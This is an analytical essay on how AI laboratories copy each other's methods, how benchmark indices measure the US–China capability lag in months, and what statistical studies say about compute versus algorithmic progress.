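Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek came close to o1 with a tenth of the training compute. Pretraining R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6 × N × D rule, so little of R1's total went into learning to reason.

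In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The accompanying expanded text filled several gaps in the January paper. It gave the make-up of the training questions, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in programming, and the results of safety tests. It also put the cost of the final training at $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. That sum excludes the base model and the trial runs on smaller models, so it covers only adding reasoning to a model DeepSeek already had.

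### Why secrecy bought so little time

Much of the method was already public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps. The same year, a method called STaR trained a model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer, which is close to the core of reasoning training. The reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO dated from 2017 and February 2024. OpenAI had combined known parts and found that they worked far better at scale than anyone had shown.

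Public research cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same papers had been available before September 2024 and no other company had released such a model. That month, everyone learned it could be done. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and John Landy broke again 46 days later. A laboratory that does not know whether an approach will work has to weigh it against dozens of others. Once a rival shows that it works, the laboratory can put its best people and chips on it. Cottier's case studies of GPT-3 suggest a similar effect, since Google and DeepMind had lacked only the belief that such a model would be useful.

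AlphaFold 2 is a comparable case from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that it could predict the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier system, but described its design only in outline. A small academic team tried to reproduce it and published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, the same day DeepMind released the details. Epoch AI puts accuracy at about 80% for RoseTTAFold and 90% for AlphaFold 2, and estimates that the academics used about half as much compute. They had achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months without the details. But they knew the general approach, so the case does not isolate the effect of knowing that a result is possible. Neither does the case of o1, because its announcement named reinforcement learning and chains of thought.

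The low price of a first version also helped. A company with a good base model could try reasoning training for a few hundred thousand dollars, while copying GPT-3 had meant pretraining a large model from scratch. The method did need a good base model. DeepSeek's researchers first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME, because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked once they moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more. By late 2024 all six followers had base models of at least that size, which may explain why they copied a secret method faster than others had copied a published one.

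The evidence suggests that access to OpenAI's outputs was the least important factor in how rivals reproduced the basic method, although it was the one OpenAI tried hardest to block. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so rivals could train only on its final answers and summaries. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says that DeepSeek did not include them deliberately. These answers probably came from older models, because the data ended in July 2024, before o1 existed. DeepSeek also applied its method to a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, too early to have been trained on o1's reasoning. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned itself and 9.3% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek ran this test in its own defence,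 and the score was far below R1's 80%. The result suggests that reasoning training can work without a stronger model to imitate, but it cannot show how much text from OpenAI's models contributed to R1.

### OpenAI's lead after o1

OpenAI kept improving its reasoning models while others copied o1. In December 2024, a month before R1 came out, it announced results for the next model in the series, o3. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI scored it at 147.1, more than seven points above R1. Grok 4 in July and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September came within a fraction of a point of o3, a tie given the uncertainty. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first rival model to score higher, in November 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the first Chinese model to do so, in January 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5 and its successors.

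Anthropic had held the ECI record when o1-preview appeared. The new model beat Anthropic's score by almost six points, about as much as the frontier had been gaining in a year. Thirteen models then set new records between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. The count slightly overstates OpenAI's lead because the company released new versions often, including expensive "Pro" ones. Still, OpenAI was ahead for all but about six weeks of those 21 months. An invention followed by a long lead is what we would expect if leadership came from breakthroughs. However, OpenAI also had far more compute than most of its followers, and this history alone doesn't show whether the lead came from the invention or the compute.

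The frontier has advanced faster since o1. Epoch AI calculates that it has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. At that rate, a fast follower five months behind trails by about six points in capability, rather than the two and a half it would have trailed by at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted later models. On three measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and a steeper one for reasoning models that started higher. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers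 and reasoning training works best.

Reasoning training may not explain the whole speed-up. In the same months, developers also started to use more reinforcement learning of all kinds and more compute on each answer. Epoch AI also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the 14 points a year include the effects of better pretraining and other improvements.

### DeepSeek's own inventions and the retreat from publishing

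DeepSeek followed OpenAI in reasoning training but originated GRPO and multi-head latent attention. It introduced the latter with its V2 model in May 2024. When a transformer writes, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the chips must keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory, which becomes a bottleneck for long texts. Multi-head latent attention stores a single compressed list of numbers for each token, from which the model can reconstruct the token's keys and values. The memory saving matters especially for reasoning models because they write so much.

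Others adopted both methods. Moonshot used multi-head latent attention in Kimi K2, released in July 2025. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trains language models to play Go, calls GRPO widely used, and *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes its popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish such details, so it is unknown whether they use either method, but they were free to because DeepSeek had published both. Publishing them may explain why DeepSeek's inventions brought it close to the frontier but never gave it the lead.

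The leading American laboratories now publish much less than they did. OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-3, but it withheld GPT-4's size, data, hardware and training method from its March 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. With o1, it also began to hide part of the model's output. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back important papers on generative AI for six months. Chinese companies have been more open on the whole, though not consistently. Epoch AI notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1, while Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024.

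Secrecy can matter even if it delays rivals by only a few months. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, three months amount to three or four points, and the gap between the top two companies has often been smaller than that. Secrecy also protects a laboratory much better before an announcement than after it, because rivals do not yet know what to copy. To keep that protection, the laboratory has to hide the result as well as the method, so it cannot sell the model for as long as it wants the secret to last.

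## Benchmark comparisons: how far followers trail

The histories of the transformer and reasoning training show how quickly a single method spreads. Benchmarks compare whole models, so they also reflect work their developers never announced. On benchmarks, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and by about five months when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. No Chinese model had taken the lead by September 2026. Among American laboratories, the lead changed hands nine times in a little over three years.

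Other reports from 2026 put the gap between the two countries at 3%, or at eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts calculate the gap from test scores.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A simple average of a model's scores would mislead, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models take all of them. The ECI instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the formula for a model's expected score is

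expected score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = slope × (capability − difficulty)

The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 145 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 95%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Nobody has to choose weights for the benchmarks, and a model can be given a capability estimate without taking every test.

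The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. For recent leading models, the 90% error range extends about three points either way. Scores also change when new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, rose from 159.4 in spring 2026 to 161.7 by September. Because each model gets a single overall score, one that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can score the same as one that is fairly good at both.

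### From a score to a lag in months

The simplest way to compute a lag is to count from the date when the frontier reached the follower's score. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, a score of 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had set a record of 156.2 on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro had raised it to 158.6 on 5 March. The frontier therefore passed Kimi K3's score 4.4 months before Kimi K3 came out. The lag is 5.3 months if counted from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex, the strongest former record-holder that Kimi K3 beats. An analyst could also treat Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 Pro as equal, since their error ranges overlap widely. The lag would then be counted from the release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April and would be only 2.8 months.

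The alternative is to fit a smooth line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 used this method and found a lag of 6.1 months, though with a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was almost two points lower. Trend lines depend less on which models are just above and below the follower. But they also smooth over real jumps, so if Kimi K3 was the start of faster Chinese progress, a trend line would be slow to show it.

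Both methods measure how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level of capability. Estimating how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier requires a forecast. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Such forecasts have a poor record. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model as close to the frontier as Kimi K3 for at least another six months.

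The lag also depends on when it is measured. It drops suddenly when a follower releases a better model, then grows by a month for every month until the next one. By the same count, the Chinese lag was 4.4 months on the day Kimi K3 was released and 5.9 months on 1 September, when K3 was still the best Chinese model. Headlines about a closing gap tend to appear on release days, when the lag is shortest.

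### The main estimates

Epoch AI compared the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 with earlier American ones, counting scores within one point as equal. It separately compared open-weight models with closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a lag from its own tests and trend lines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured models' hacking skills, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises its results in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives percentage figures from Stanford University and the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence.

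| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
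| AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Stanford, in China Daily | Best American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Leading American and Chinese models, autumn 2026 | About 3% |

The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4. The four-month minimum probably comes from DeepSeek's R1, which in January 2025 beat a record that OpenAI had set four months earlier.

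Open-weight models trailed by three months and Chinese models by seven over almost the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The open-weight lag is probably shorter because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, and because Epoch AI used a more generous rule for ties in that comparison.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average 8 points below the frontier from January to May 2026. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise that far (8 / 14 × 12), but matching models by date gave a lag of only four months. The date-based lag is shorter because of how Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty. It recomputed the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and treated an open-weight model as level with an older record-holder if it scored higher in at least 5% of the runs.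 An open-weight model could therefore count as having caught up when it was probably worse but might have been equal.

When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The remaining one-month difference is within the margin of error, because the 90% range for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or about six to nine months at the average pace. Four months is best read as the shortest lag the data allow, and six or seven months as the likely lag.

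### "Nearly closed" and "eight months behind"

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% and called it "effectively closed". The figure probably comes from the voting site Arena (formerly LMArena), which earlier editions used for this comparison. Leading models have Arena ratings of around 1,500, so a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points. Since a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, a 40-point lead means the American model would win about 56% of votes. But votes measure which answers people like, and two models can answer an everyday question equally well even if only one of them could carry out a week-long programming project.

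Percentages also make gaps look small when the scale starts far from zero. On the ECI, Kimi K3 is 3.2% below Claude Fable 5, the record-holder when Kimi K3 came out. A year of progress at the frontier is only about 9% of Claude Fable 5's score, so the 3.2% gap is equivalent to more than four months of progress. On Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, the gap narrowed from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Converting these figures into months would require knowing how fast that measure rises in a year.

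The choice of tests makes a further difference. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. It used nine benchmarks from five fields, including two that were not public. DeepSeek did well on the public mathematics tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
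|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions (public) | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Translating programs between languages (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

Part of the contrast with GPT-5.5 arises because the public tests are nearly saturated, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. But DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics competitions and trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the private tests, which saturation cannot explain. Either DeepSeek tuned its model to the kinds of problem that appear in public benchmarks, or the model is better at mathematics than at other things. Nine benchmarks are not enough to tell which explanation is right, although Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models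 on private tests.

CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers the chip export controls, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. The ECI supports its finding for this model. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scores 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. However, DeepSeek no longer had the best Chinese model by this measure. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores 151, which implies a lag of about five months.

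Assessments of Kimi K3 were equally mixed. It beat every American model in Arena's test of building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported its release. The newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, scaling01 measured a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months by matching, or 2.9 months by trend. But short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model operates software, made up 58% of that index, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

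Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks also favoured Kimi K3's strengths. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, 24 covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its general ability. He works for a competitor, but government testers also found a large weakness.

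In July CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases on average. The Decoder connects these results with an American official's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. The assessment covers one field and gives no lag in months, so it does not refute the ECI estimate of about five months, but it does show that the lag can be much longer for some skills than for others.

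Unreleased models complicate the comparison. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161. No public model reached that score until 23 April. Counting Mythos Preview hardly changes the date when the frontier passed Kimi K3's level, because GPT-5.4 Pro passed it in early March. It matters more for how far ahead the leaders are, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model in its own research while outsiders compare older ones.

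### Changes of lead among American laboratories

Epoch AI's scores show who held the record from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to 1 September 2026. The margin is the number of ECI points by which each new leader beat the previous record.

| Leader | Model that took the lead | Margin | Months in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | | 11.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
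| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 0.8 | at least 2.8 |

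The lead changed about once every four months, but OpenAI held it roughly four fifths of the time. Only one of the nine changes, which came with the first reasoning models, was clearly larger than the error in the scores. In the other eight, the error ranges of the old and new leaders overlapped, so the order may have depended on release dates or the mix of tests. The ECI may also underrate Claude models, whose strengths differ somewhat from the pattern it captures. The safest reading is that two or three American companies were close to level for most of this period, and that a new method once put one of them clearly ahead.

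Other companies came close without taking the lead. Meta's Llama 3.1 was about one point below the record in July 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 was less than one point below it a year later. By August 2026 both companies were more than six points behind, and their best models scored lower than Kimi K3. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

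### Fast following without overtaking

The strongest benchmark evidence that fast following works comes from the period after September 2024, when the frontier's pace rose from 6 points a year to 14. A follower that had continued at the old pace would have fallen almost 15 points further behind by July 2026. Kimi K3 was only 5 points behind, so whatever made the leaders faster also reached Chinese laboratories within months.

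Chinese models have not come closer in capability, even though their lag in months has shrunk. In May 2024 DeepSeek-V2 was 3 points below the best American model, which amounted to a lag of 14 months because the frontier had barely moved since GPT-4. Two years later, a gap of 5 points amounted to about five months. Given the errors in the scores, the gap in points may not have changed at all. Because the frontier now advances faster, each month of delay leaves Chinese models more points behind than it did in 2024.

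American companies made all eighteen models that set records between March 2023 and June 2026. The lead changed hands more often among Chinese companies than among American ones, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai each held the Chinese lead at some point in the first half of 2026. Gul sees this turnover as a strength, because China can stay near the frontier even if one or two of its companies fail. The turnover also means that the national lag is that of whichever Chinese company did best that month, and a typical Chinese laboratory is further behind.

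These comparisons don't show why the lag persists. Chinese laboratories may trail because they have fewer chips, in which case more chips would let them catch up or even lead. Or they may trail because they wait for others to show what works, and would then stay a few months behind however many chips they had. Heavy use of distillation could also keep them behind, since the stronger model has to exist first. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast of a lag of up to nine months. That forecast is based partly on tighter chip controls, so it fits the first explanation better.

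Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest that the first explanation is incomplete. It estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. Six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about a hundredth of the compute. This comparison does not show what Moonshot could have done with xAI's chips, or how much it gained from methods that other laboratories had paid to discover.

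## Statistical studies: how much of the lead compute explains

Comparing two models, such as Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, shows only that a follower can sometimes manage with much less hardware than a leader. Statistical studies compare hundreds of models to separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods. An MIT study found that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Other estimates put compute's share at roughly 40–60%, and correcting some doubtful compute figures lowers the MIT result too.

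### The MIT regression

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute with the 6 × N × D rule. Then they fitted this equation to the data:

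ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, which the left-hand side converts into log-odds, so that 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. Percentages flatten out as they approach 100, but log-odds rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of compute. On the right, β₀ is a constant, c is training compute, and β is the rise in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute.

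The other three terms cover everything except compute. δ depends on which of three periods, each nine to twelve months long, a model came out in, and captures progress that all developers shared. ν depends on the developer and captures whatever makes a company's models consistently better than their compute and release date would predict, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained about an individual model.

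The estimate of β was 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing any other effect by β converts it into factors of ten of compute. For example, δ was 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

Differences between developers were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varied within companies, where models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

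Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in scores, developer effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45%. The figure of 80–90% comes from a separate calculation that covers only the best models. Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the top model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the top model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

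The table shows what changed between those two models, and between the first model from a major developer to score 15% and the smallest later one to do so.

| | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30% to 85% | 17% to 18% |
| Training compute | 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Effect of compute on log-odds | +2.9 | −1.4 |
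| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect of individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Gains from compute and from methods multiply each other, so a fair comparison uses their logarithms. The base-10 logarithm is 3.7 for the 5,000-fold gain from compute and about 0.9 for the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, so compute accounts for about 81% of the combined gain and shared progress for about 19%. Comparing 5,000 with 7.5 directly would make compute look hundreds of times more important.

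### Problems with the 80–90% figure

The 5,000-fold growth in compute depends on a guess about GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the model's size or data, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which imply 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is probably far too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs up to 2025 above 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model from a company known for huge data centres, is 5 × 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4, compute grew about 600-fold, and its share falls from 81% to 76%. An overestimate would also help to explain why GPT-4.5 seems to do so much worse than expected from its compute (the −1.3 in the table).

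The study repeats the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures, and scale is still the largest factor. But the top model is then DeepSeek-V3, whose compute figure is also wrong. The study lists 10²⁵·⁸ operations, which is what the formula gives if N is all 671 billion parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, rather than the 80 times implied by the study's figure. With the study's own value of β, a fourfold increase explains only about a quarter of the difference between the two models' scores. The same mistake makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

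Splitting the sample also changes the estimate of compute's share. For the 61 larger models from major developers, the ones nearest the frontier, tenfold more compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, and shared progress was equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one. Those numbers would reduce compute's share to about two thirds, even with the 5,000-fold growth. They are imprecise because 61 models are few for an equation with so many terms. In the full sample, the estimate for shared progress is just as high in the middle period as in the last. Taken literally, this means the field's methods stopped improving for most of a year, which is hard to believe.

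The sample ends as reasoning models were spreading, and the study leaves out the ten it had data on, including o1, because they use a lot of compute while answering. Adding them makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The study's reliance on one benchmark seems to be a smaller limitation than its exclusion of reasoning models. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute's share was 75% for the top model in the first period and 73% in the last.

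The developer effects are also hard to interpret, because they include anything that raises scores without adding to a model's own training compute, such as distillation. Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from text written by larger models, which may explain much of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down one of its larger models and retraining what remained on the larger model's outputs, and the compute figure seems to cover only the retraining. The comparison group is also odd, because most of the 809 models are versions of 211 base models that other people had adapted, so the regression compares Microsoft with many hobbyists.

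The regression cannot measure secret sauce for the leading companies. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about tenfold and Anthropic's about ninefold, but the errors are so large that neither estimate is clearly different from no advantage. The breakdown of the best models covers growth over two years, so it does not explain why one laboratory is ahead of another in a given month. Two leading laboratories may differ in compute by a factor of two or three, while models from a single company differ in efficiency by a factor of 41. Some of that variation comes from specialisation and errors in the compute figures, but even a small part of it could determine which of two well-funded rivals is ahead.

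The regression also cannot test whether ideas made the scaling possible. The transformer and scaling laws count largely as compute in the equation, because their main effect was that companies trained bigger models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute. Their data support this conclusion but provide much less evidence about whether better access would be enough.

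### Ho's earlier estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied a longer period and found a larger role for methods. They used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured their loss on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They started from the known relationship between loss, parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and let both inputs become more effective over time:

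loss = A / (N × e^(aY))^p + B / (D × e^(bY))^q

Y is the number of years since a starting date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods make parameters and data more effective. If a is 0.7, for example, one parameter is as effective after a year as two were at the start. The researchers estimated a and b along with the constants A, B, p and q. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted well for models left out of the fitting.

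"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. From 2014 to 2023, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. Comparing pairs of models directly gave compute a share of 60–95%, with the higher values for recent models. Between an early transformer in 2018 and GPT-3, larger models and more data accounted for 93% of the improvement. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in compute, or nearly two years of average algorithmic progress.

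Ho and colleagues warn that their data do not directly show a 22,000-fold saving. New methods and larger training runs arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The equation also assumes that an improvement helps small and large models equally, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest otherwise.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out a deeper problem. The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year, when Anthropic's, for instance, could be better than xAI's. Such differences would not bias the estimates if they were unrelated to compute, but laboratories decide how much compute to use for training after testing their methods in small trials.

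If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the regression overestimates the effect of data and underestimates progress in methods, because it measures data but not the quality of methods. The error reverses if laboratories with weak methods compensate with scale. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A moderate positive correlation (0.5) between data and quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and an equally strong negative correlation produced 93%.

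Some evidence suggests that Ho's estimate overstates the rate of progress. In experiments that varied the data and held the method fixed, the exponent on data was about 0.37, while Ho's regression gave about 0.04. The estimate divides by this exponent, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If the whole estimate were wrong by that much, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two figures could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later accepted that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

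Whitfill's objection also applies to the MIT study. The study's developer effects remove lasting differences between companies, but not differences between one company's models. If a company gives its largest compute budget to the recipe that did best in trials, the estimate for compute includes some of the recipe's effect, and the 80–90% figure is too high.

One way to reduce the problem is to measure the effect of compute only among models built with the same methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others, did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in four sizes. Within a generation, differences in capability should therefore reflect compute. Ho and his co-authors then applied the relationship between compute and capability to other models and treated the rest of the improvement as progress in methods. They estimated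 a gain of about sixfold a year, but the first two generations gave estimates of four- or fivefold and the third gave twentyfold. The full range ran from no gain to 50-fold.

The table makes these estimates comparable. The two annual rows use the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figure of about fivefold annual growth in compute for the largest models.

| Estimate | Growth in compute | Gain from methods | Compute's share |
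|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, best models | 5,000-fold | 7.5-fold | 81% |
| The same, with GPT-4.5 at Grok 4's level | 600-fold | 7.5-fold | 76% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2014 to 2023 | 1,000,000-fold | 22,000-fold | 58% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, per year | 5-fold | 6-fold | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess, per year | 5-fold | 10-fold | 41% |

The last row is Anson Ho's judgment after reviewing the literature. His range of 2- to 50-fold would put compute's share between 29% and 70%. He also counts better training data and post-training as methods. Compute matters a great deal in all these studies, but the claim that it explains nearly everything depends on the MIT figures, which have the most doubtful compute estimates for top models.

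### Reaching an old level cheaply

Better methods can advance the frontier or make an existing level of capability cheaper to reach. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls these the performance effect and the access effect. A method that doubles efficiency lets a small laboratory build what only a large one could afford before. It also lets the large laboratory build something better, so the small one gets closer to last year's frontier but not necessarily to this year's.

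Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost OpenAI about $43,000. By early 2026, a small open project called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly breaks down this 600-fold fall into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from making better use of the chips, and eightfold from better data. The breakdown is a guess by someone who has never trained a language model, but it shows how costs can fall a lot without any great invention.

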